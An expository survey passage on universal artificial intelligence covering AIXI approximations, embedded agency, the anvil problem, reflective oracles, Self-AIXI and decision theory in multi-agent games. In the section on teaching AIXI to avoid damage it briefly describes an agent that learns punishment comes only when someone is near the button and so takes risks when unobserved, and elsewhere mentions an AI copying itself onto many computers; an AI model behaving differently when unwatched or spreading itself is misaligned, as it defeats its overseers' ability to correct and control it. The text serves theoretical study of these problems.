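The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, sampling a limited number of possible futures from its model rather than going through all of them. It tries promising actions more often and the others occasionally, and it averages the rewards that follow each action. The more futures it samples, the closer these averages come to the values that an exhaustive search of the same model would find.

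Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. They didn't give it the rules, so it had to learn by trial and error. Leike and Hutter call the applications impressive, and Genewein and colleagues consider the work some progress towards practical algorithms.

The agent gives up universality. Suppose the bus is late every seventh day. A short program can generate this pattern, so Solomonoff's predictor soon learns it. A context tree that looks back only five days never will, because five punctual days in a row are followed equally often by a punctual day and a late one. Looking back six days would solve this case, but no fixed depth is enough if the bus is late on every prime-numbered day. Extra computing time improves the agent's planning but adds no hypotheses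 to its model. AIXItl is much slower, but Hutter expects its behaviour to approach AIXI's as its limits on time and length increase.

### Neural networks as universal predictors

A neural network can represent far more patterns than a context tree of modest depth. The case for regarding trained networks as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor starts from the fact that prediction and compression are the same problem. Standard coding methods can use a predictor to compress a file to about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it. If the commuter's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the actual outcome on each of 1,000 days, her record shrinks from 1,000 bits to about 152.

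Developers usually train language models to minimise log loss too. Suppose a network learns from many unlabelled bus logs, half from the good line and half from the bad one. It achieves the lowest possible average loss by predicting exactly as the Bayesian mixture does, giving a punctual bus a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.375 after one late bus. A network that reaches this minimum behaves as if it applied Bayes' rule to each new log, even though its parameters no longer change.

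If the training data come from a universal machine running random programs, the best predictor is Solomonoff's mixture. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind in 2024, and Genewein and colleagues cite the work to support their claim that such training could in principle reach the universal limit. In practice, the experimenter has to stop each program after a limited time, so the network learns from a computable substitute for the mixture. Training also isn't guaranteed to find the predictor with the lowest loss. And because any trained network is computable, some computable sequence will defeat its predictions at every step, as with any computable predictor.

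Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text can be seen as universal compression with limited resources, and that it improves with scale. On their account, adding explicit planning, as in AIXI, would then produce a general agent. They also cite work suggesting that the predictor could do most of AIXI's planning, an idea developed in the Self-AIXI agent. The argument is an analogy, because the optimum for internet text is a mixture of the processes that produced it, and nobody has shown that this mixture covers all computable environments or gives them weights close to Solomonoff's.

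*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* proves a more limited connection. It considers Bayesian models with continuous parameters, a class that can include neural networks. Such a model gives a log $x$ of $n$ entries a probability $Z_n(x)$, which is the average of the probabilities that all its parameter settings give to the log, weighted by a prior. Under certain computability conditions,

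$$-\log M(x) \le -\log Z_n(x) + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant depends on the model but not on the log. Solomonoff's predictor therefore compresses every log at least as well as the Bayesian model does, apart from a fixed cost.

The proof constructs a single program that imitates the model. The program picks a region of the parameter space with probability proportional to the region's prior weight, and generates the next entry using the parameters at the region's centre. It keeps narrowing the region as the log grows, fast enough that the errors add up to a finite total. The program's probability for any log then differs from the model's by a factor of at most about 5.2. By dominance, $M$ gives the log at least a fixed fraction of the program's probability.

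When the entries are independent draws from one distribution, and some further conditions hold, singular learning theory gives the loss a model incurs by having to learn its parameters. The main part of that loss is $\lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures the model's effective complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so with two parameters and 1,000 entries the loss is about 10 bits. In a neural network, many parameter settings can produce the same predictions, and $\lambda$ can be smaller. If $\lambda$ were one half, the loss for 1,000 entries would be about 5 bits.

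This puts the two notions of simplicity, program length and effective number of parameters, in the same bound. The bound guarantees that Solomonoff's predictor does about as well as the Bayesian model or better, but it doesn't limit how far the model falls short of Solomonoff's predictor. The bound also concerns an average over all parameter settings, whereas ordinary training produces one setting. The part that involves $\lambda$ doesn't apply to text or to an agent's history, where each entry depends on earlier ones.

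### What would make a network with search an approximation of AIXI

The network would first have to predict well across a broad, stated class of environments, including ones unlike its training data. Dominance guarantees this for Solomonoff's predictor. A comparable result for a network would limit its extra loss in every environment in the class. A low average loss on a collection of text doesn't establish such a limit.

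It would also have to predict the consequences of its own actions, and records of other people's actions can be misleading. Suppose a woman takes the bus only when a friend has phoned to say it is coming, and she leaves the calls out of her log, where the bus is always on time. A network trained on such logs would predict a punctual bus whenever someone takes it, and an agent relying on that prediction would be left waiting at the stop. Genewein and colleagues note that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, for such causal reasons.

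Planning requires more from a predictor than a low average error, because a search for the action with the highest predicted reward tends to select actions whose reward is overestimated. If a model is right about 999 actions but greatly overestimates the reward of one, its average error may be small, but the search will pick that one. The predictions therefore need to be accurate for the histories that the planner might bring about. The system would also have to keep learning from its whole history and plan far enough ahead to make exploration worthwhile, as AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

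With all this in place, one could try to prove that the system's expected reward approaches AIXI's as its computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far the planning software now built around language models, or further training with rewards, meets AIXI's standard. They describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

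## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of its own environment

A program that predicted and planned almost as well as AIXI would run on a physical computer, which would be part of the world the program was trying to predict. A power cut or an engineer tampering with the hardware could change the program's computation. AIXI's definition excludes this possibility, because the same formula always determines AIXI's actions, whatever happens in the environment.

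### The player and the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can change his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. Her brain is made of the same material as everything around it and is much smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of the world. She can also change how she thinks, for better or worse.

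Alexei and AIXI are dualistic agents, which stand outside their environment and touch it only through actions and percepts. Emmy is an embedded agent, a part of the environment she reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant divide the problems of embedded agents into four overlapping areas:

- Decision theory concerns how an agent can compare its possible actions when its own choice is just another fact about the world.
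- Embedded world-models concern how an agent can model a world that is too big to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or improve itself, without losing its original goals.
- Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can prevent its own parts from working against it or each other.

An agent's knowledge of itself can lead it to get even a trivial decision wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

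Such a proof exists, although it looks impossible. If the agent found it, the agent would take the $5, and the claim "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" would be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its first half is false. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a claim is provable if we can prove that a proof of it would make it true. An agent that searches long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5.

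AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses take its action as an input rather than predicting it. But for the same reason, they leave out the machine that produces the action.

### The anvil argument

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) develops an objection by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, partly as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia. The argument has four steps:

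1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and outputs percepts.
2. None of these programs contains AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, even a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the hypotheses.
3. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis on which its own choices depend on a machine that an anvil could smash. When it plans, it assumes that it will go on choosing the best action with its memory intact.
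4. If AIXI sees something to gain from dropping an anvil on its own computer, it may do so.

Suppose AIXI gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that smashing its computer's case with an anvil would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. If the hypothesis is false, AIXI believes it would lose one step's reward and then carry on as before. These are the same numbers as for action R in the earlier example with two worlds, so AIXI should drop the anvil if it has more than four steps left. In reality, the anvil would destroy the computer, and AIXI would never choose another action.

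The first two steps follow from AIXI's definition. The move from the third step to the fourth is weaker, because AIXI can predict an event's effects without representing its cause. One of its programs might output a reward of 0 forever after an anvil falls, or it might stop producing percepts, which is the interpretation of death discussed earlier. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that even a dualistic agent can predict that an anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs. He considers the dualistic model fairly safe as long as the agent's brain never breaks, ages or responds to drugs.

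The dispute is then whether AIXI would learn about such dangers in time. In the discussion below his essay, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one.

### Teaching AIXI to avoid damage

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, thinks that AIXI could learn to avoid damage if its engineers fitted it with sensors that lower its reward when something threatens its body. Like a child, the agent could respond to this pain signal long before understanding it. Solomonoff's predictor is very good at generalising, so after eight painful hazards it should recognise a ninth.

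Pain signals work best for dangers that build up gradually, such as the heat of a fire. *The Problem with AIXI* describes several that don't:

- Engineers can punish an agent for going near any cliff, but not if its job is to rescue climbers. It has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.
- If the agent tampers with its memory and thereby forgets the tampering, it has nothing to learn from.
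- If the programmers don't foresee a hazard, nobody will press the punishment button. AIXI learns to predict what they consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly.
- The agent may notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and approach the cliff when nobody is there.

Mild punishment might not deter the agent anyway if it suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. Bensinger estimates that the threatened punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still collect. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, that is 20 points.

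People face some of these problems too. One commenter on the essay wrote that their own children would have been maimed or killed by now without a parent watching. Another imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act there, so it could learn what destruction does without being completely destroyed. Whether it would draw the right conclusion about its last machine depends on how it generalises.

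Wyeth's other proposal concerns actions that AIXI didn't choose. If engineers hold a magnet near the computer, the robot's arm might move right even though AIXI's formula output "left". Under the usual definition, AIXI continues from a history that records "right" and plans as if it will control all its later actions, so it doesn't learn that magnets interfere with its choices.

Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates, from the percepts, what AIXI would have chosen at every earlier step. Because the percepts also show what the arm really did, the agent can learn the rule "near a magnet, left comes out as right", which is an ordinary computable fact about the environment. Wyeth proved that if a program can describe the interference, this agent does exactly as well as an undisturbed AIXI in a world whose rules include the interference. After enough harmless experiments,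 the physical rules that explain the magnets would presumably also predict that an anvil interferes with every later action.

That last step is informal, and the proof assumes that the agent can recalculate AIXI's choices exactly, which no program can do. An approximation that received more computing power might mistake its own earlier, poorer choices for interference. The method also relies on an accurate record of past percepts. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau says that an agent would generally struggle to notice that its memory had been rewritten. He adds that if the environment can rewrite the agent's memory, a deterministic policy can't always be optimal, whereas AIXI needs no randomness in the dualistic model.

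### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth's correction leaves AIXI's hypotheses unchanged. A more direct way to embed AIXI is to let its hypotheses also predict its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call Joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. When Wyeth (2025) announced the paper, he wrote that he couldn't find a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, although many people had assumed that Joint AIXI would fail.

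Joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as one long sequence and applies Solomonoff's predictor to all of it. To predict the next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, it calculates

$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \frac{\xi(h a e)}{\xi(h a)},$$

and it chooses actions that maximise expected reward under these predictions. A single program can now generate both the actions and the percepts, so the agent can consider the possibility that the same laws govern both. The division always works because the universal prior gives every history some probability.

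This formula turns the agent's choice into evidence about the world. Suppose the commuter considers two hypotheses equally likely. On one, the bus line is good and she takes the bus 80% of the time. On the other, the line is bad and she takes it 20% of the time. If she treats her action as an input, the probability of a punctual bus is 0.6, as before. If she reasons like Joint AIXI, choosing the bus raises the weight of "good" from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of a punctual bus becomes

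$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

If only one morning mattered, she would walk in the first case and take the bus in the second, although she has seen nothing new. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world.

They test Joint AIXI on a world that copies its action, so action 0 brings a reward of 0 and action 1 a reward of 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, had already solved the same problem for a passive predictor. In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11, the odd bits are arbitrary and every even bit repeats the one before. They write that any child would soon see the pattern, but they proved that for some choices of the odd bits, Solomonoff's predictions of the even bits never converge to certainty.

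The same result applies to Joint AIXI if an adversary picks its actions. For some action sequences, the probability it assigns to the correct percept falls below some fixed level infinitely often. If that level is 0.99, then after a thousand such steps the probability it has assigned to the whole percept sequence is at most about 0.00004, and in the limit it goes to zero. This can't happen with AIXI's own mixture, because the copying world has a short program and dominance therefore keeps the probability above a fixed positive value.

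The lost probability goes to the possibility that no further percept comes, rather than to the wrong percept, because Solomonoff's predictor is a semimeasure. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and the remaining 0.199 to no further bit coming. Rescaling the first two numbers to add up to one gives the correct bit a probability of almost 0.999.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled predictor does learn the pattern, whatever the odd bits are. A computable rule determines the even bits, so one can detect a program's first wrong even bit, cut off its output at that bit, and treat it as a program that prints a finite string and stops. As a sequence gets longer, programs that print exactly the sequence so far and stop have a vanishing share of the total weight. Changing the last bit alters their weight by at most a constant factor, so the wrong prediction's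 share vanishes too.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to every deterministic, computable environment that keeps sending percepts. With the rescaled predictor, the probability Joint AIXI assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever actions it takes. They suspect that this doesn't hold for stochastic environments, but the question is open. They also don't show how quickly the agent learns.

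It is also unproved whether Joint AIXI fails when it picks its own actions. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and the agent may never produce one. For example, if it always chose action 1 in the copying world, its history would be an endless string of ones, which Solomonoff's predictor learns easily. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because none of Joint AIXI's hypotheses generates its real actions, so the usual guarantees don't apply. Reflective oracles, explained in the next section, remove this mismatch.

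### Agents as bits in the world's memory

Joint AIXI can predict its own actions, but it is still computed outside the environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's program and memory are part of the environment, which can rewrite them, but an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the program. An environment's response can then depend on the program itself. For any agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment.

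In the second stage, the environment also runs the program. The agent begins as a string of bits on the environment's tape, and the environment uses this part of its tape like any other memory. Let $\pi_1$ be the initial bits and $\pi_t$ the contents of that part at step $t$. The value of a history of contents is

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big].$$

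Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the next contents, $u$ is the utility of the history and $\gamma$ is the weight of that step. The best agent is the string $\pi_1$ with the highest value among all strings up to a given length.

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, but here there is only one, over the initial bits. The environment computes everything after that. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that they too are part of the environment.

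Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. If an unprotected heart has a 10% chance of being hit at each step, it lasts about 10 steps on average. A wall of cells that reduced the chance to 1% would extend this to about 100 steps, so the initial square with the wall is better. With enough cells, the best square might instead detect gliders and move out of the way.

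The anvil needs no special treatment in this model. If anvils destroy computers, $\rho$ includes this, and an initial program that drops one on itself has a low value. But Orseau and Ring admit they know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the actual universe.

Hibbard finds the framework elegant but says that it provides no basis for solving the problem of embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions, under which even a stone counts as an agent, is a useful theory of intelligence. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau defends the framework's generality by arguing that the real world is just as general. An AI might copy itself onto many computers, for example, and nobody could then say where the agent ended. He attributes any difficulty in using the framework to the world. His defence answers the objection that the framework is too general better than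 the objection that its equation gives little guidance. The equation scores finished designs without specifying how they reason, whereas AIXI's formula describes how an agent learns and plans.

### Agents smaller than their world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, add the assumption that the environment can run any program but each part of it changes according to the same local rule. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its eight neighbours.

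The agent is a finite part of this environment, with inputs, outputs and an internal state. If the cells that can influence its internal state are exactly its input cells, the ordinary interaction loop can describe the agent and the rest of the environment. The dualistic picture can therefore accurately describe an embedded agent. But the agent is always smaller than its environment and can't produce every possible behaviour. An agent with ten internal cells, each on or off, has 1,024 internal states, so its behaviour must eventually repeat if its input never changes.

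Lewandowski and colleagues want to measure how well such an agent keeps adapting. They define its interactivity as

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

where behaviour means both inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. Interactivity is high if future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. If the next 1,000 bits of behaviour are all zeros, both terms are small and the difference is close to zero. If they are coin tosses, both terms are about 1,000 and the difference is again close to zero.

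The definition also gives a high score to some agents that don't learn. If an agent keeps repeating a stored block of 1,000 coin tosses, its next 1,000 bits are complex on their own but easy to predict from the past. Interactivity alone is therefore a doubtful measure of adaptation. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity, but they call the link between interactivity and adaptation a speculative thesis.

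Since $K$ is uncomputable, the practical version uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that keeps learning with a copy frozen at the present moment. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning predictor's. If the frozen copy's error at some step is 0.5 and the learning predictor's is 0.2, that step adds 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. An agent that stops learning scores zero, because the two predictors are then identical. The stored block of coin tosses no longer scores highly once the predictor has learned it.

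In the experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximise this score. A linear predictor forecast the actions, and a deep neural network chose them. When the network was also linear, the agent sustained its interactivity, and its actions followed a gradually changing wave. Widening the network raised the score slightly, and deepening it raised the score a lot. When the network used ReLU, a standard nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure.

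The linear predictor may have favoured the linear network, so the result doesn't show that nonlinear networks adapt poorly in general. The agent also had no outside world and was scored only on interactivity. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn other behaviours of the same or lower interactivity, including ones that earn reward, but the experiment didn't test this.

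## Agents that predict themselves and each other

An agent's world may contain other agents that try to predict it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin showing heads or tails. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second gets it if they differ. Suppose two AIXI agents play this game repeatedly. The first agent's environment consists of the rules plus the second agent's policy. Because AIXI is uncomputable, none of the first agent's hypotheses describes this environment, and the second agent has the same problem.

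AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if the true environment has a positive weight in its mixture. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each Bayesian player in a repeated game gives some weight to the policies the others follow, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy. Two AIXI agents don't meet the condition, so neither theorem shows that they will learn to predict each other, though they still might.

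### Why the obvious repairs fail

Some small sets of policies do satisfy the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever weights a player gives these policies, its best reply has the same form, so the other player has already considered it. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, breaks the condition, because the best reply may then be a policy outside the set.

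*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 adds player 1's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Player 1 may not have considered this new policy. If player 1 adds it, player 1's best policy may also change, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that already contains the best replies to mixtures of its own policies.

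The players can't solve it by simulating each other, either. If each player in matching pennies runs the other's program to see which side it will choose, player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's again, and so on forever, so neither player ever chooses. No pair of definite choices would be stable anyway, because the loser would always want to turn its coin over.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

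Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution uses a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. A program sends the reflective oracle the code of some program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$ to find out whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. $T$ may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The first program doesn't have to run $T$, which avoids the endless simulation.

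An oracle that always gave the same answer to a given question would get some questions wrong. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

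A reflective oracle may therefore answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. Let $q$ be the chance that it says yes to the contrary program, which then outputs 1 with probability $1-q$:

- If $1-q$ is above one half, the oracle must always say yes, so $q=1$. But then $1-q=0$, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-q$ is below one half, the oracle must always say no, so $q=0$. But then $1-q=1$, which is also a contradiction.
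- If $q$ is one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle is then allowed to answer at random, so everything is consistent.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever without output. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.7, but either answer is allowed in between. If its answers change from yes to no at 0.6, other programs can treat 0.6 as the probability of a 1 and 0.4 as the probability of a 0, which turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

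Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof didn't provide a way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates one:

1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. At stage $k$, write a table that gives the chance of a yes for each of the first $k$ questions, in multiples of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, using the table as the oracle, and check for contradictions.
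4. If there are none, extend the table to one more question and use finer probabilities. If no extension works, go back and change an earlier table.

The search can't run out of tables, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle always gives a table that passes. Each table has finitely many extensions, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers eventually settle. The resulting oracle is therefore limit-computable, but there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables for just ten questions.

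### Learning to play known and unknown games

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all the programs with access to a particular reflective oracle. Its mixture over these hypotheses is also one of them. Its policy must also be a program with access to the oracle, but exact ties between actions could prevent this, as they did for ordinary AIXI.

The oracle can break ties. Suppose the agent must choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

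$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2},$$

using one half as the threshold. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent chooses $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. The agent's policy is therefore a program that consults the oracle, so other reflective AIXI agents have it among their hypotheses.

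Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, study such agents in repeated games where each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' past actions but doesn't know their policies. They prove that ordinary Bayesian planning is enough for the agents' play to come arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. The 2016 paper claimed a similar result, but Wyeth and colleagues say its statement and proof were not entirely correct.

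Bayesian planning can fail if the players don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 1 could win every round by always choosing heads, and player 2 could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither switches, because each has a dogmatic prior that predicts a reward of 0 forever if it departs from its pattern. A player who knew the payoffs couldn't hold this prior, because it would know that winning choices earn a reward. The players meet the grain-of-truth condition and correctly predict what they see, yet they never approach an equilibrium.

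Thompson sampling overcomes this problem because the agent sometimes acts on a hypothesis in which deviating is safe. If all the agents use it, the probability that each one's policy is within any chosen distance of the best response approaches 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents don't know at first that the others exist. Their policies are limit-computable if the oracle is. The theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes, and the agents generally don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

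These results seem to conflict with an impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. Adding a tiny random number to the payoffs gives exact equality probability zero. The players then stop randomising, and either they fail to predict each other or at least one of them fails to exploit what it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two values are exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but the equilibrium depends on an oracle that can adjust the players' beliefs exactly.

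All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate agents, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Self-AIXI

An agent that predicts only itself can more reasonably use one oracle for all its beliefs. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by searching for the best action at every future step, but Self-AIXI searches only over its next action and predicts the rest of its behaviour. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over the policies it might be following. After history $h$, it chooses

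$$\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts.

The commuter's choice over two mornings depends on what she predicts she will do on the second. Taking the bus first was worth more than walking (1.239 against 1.235) only because she would use what she learned. If she expects to walk on the second morning whatever happens, taking the bus first is worth only 1.185. If $s$ is her probability that she will use what she learns, the bus is worth $1.185 + 0.054s$, so she should take it only if she is at least 93% sure that she will use the information.

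Self-AIXI's predictions improve because its history contains its own past choices. Each choice was the best given the agent's predictions at the time, and $\zeta$ can learn this pattern and predict that it will continue. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a similar process for agents that search $k$ steps ahead. Once such an agent has learned to predict its own $k$-step planning, searching $k$ steps and then relying on that prediction amounts to planning $2k$ steps ahead.

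Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible, but they didn't construct a set of policies that satisfies this. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. The convergence proof also needs a technical assumption about situations the agent doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies it.

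### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights on policies, and its percepts change only the weights on environments. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google combine the two in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents' hypotheses are "universes", and each universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, it updates its weights even before it receives a percept:

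$$w(\lambda\mid h a)=\frac{w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'}w(\lambda'\mid h)\,\lambda'(a\mid h)}.$$

Joint AIXI also updates this way, so choosing the bus raised the commuter's probability of a punctual ride from 0.6 to 0.78.

Evidential decision theory would have her plan with 0.78, because it treats her choice as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory would have her use 0.6, because her choice doesn't affect how good the bus line is. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible. They also consider it closer to how current AI models work, since these models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an action as an outside intervention.

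An agent's action can be informative because other agents may resemble it. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, for example, or separate agents may find the same solution to a problem. The theory measures how strongly a universe links the agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$ by

$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose an agent believes that it and its twin either both always cooperate or both always defect, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each policy and each of the two universes has a weight of one half, so the link is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)=1$ bit. If the link is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

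A simplicity prior favours universes with similar agents because they take fewer bits to describe. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing one agent and a copy of it takes only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the average link is always positive. The result doesn't show that any particular opponent resembles the agent, or that the agent should treat its own choice as evidence when deciding what to do.

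### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The choice between the two decision theories matters most when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent cares only about its own reward and knows that its opponent is a copy.

| The agent's action | Its reward if the twin cooperates | Its reward if the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

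Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice can't influence its twin's and defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the twin runs the same program, so the agent should expect 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

The twin needn't be a perfect copy. Suppose the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability $m$. Cooperating is worth $2m$, while defecting is worth $m + 3(1-m) = 3-2m$. An evidential agent cooperates if $m$ is above 0.75.

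Defenders of causal decision theory can accept all these probabilities and still reject the conclusion. They would say that by cooperating, the agent gets good news about its twin but gives up a reward of 1. The mathematics of universes doesn't settle this dispute, since an agent could also plan causally with the same mixture. Because Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly for the cooperation it allows, that cooperation isn't independent evidence for the rule.

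### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others' policies stay fixed. Meulemans and colleagues argue that holding the other policies fixed can be misleading when the policies are related. They therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions are linked to those of others. In the approximate version, an agent's predictions may differ slightly from what happens.

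Embedded Bayesian agents provably converge to approximate equilibria of this kind in repeated games, provided that each assigns a positive prior probability to the true universe. That universe includes the agent's own policy, so the agent learns to predict both itself and the other players. In more general environments, where agents observe different things, they converge to a version of the equilibrium that allows for correlations between their private histories.

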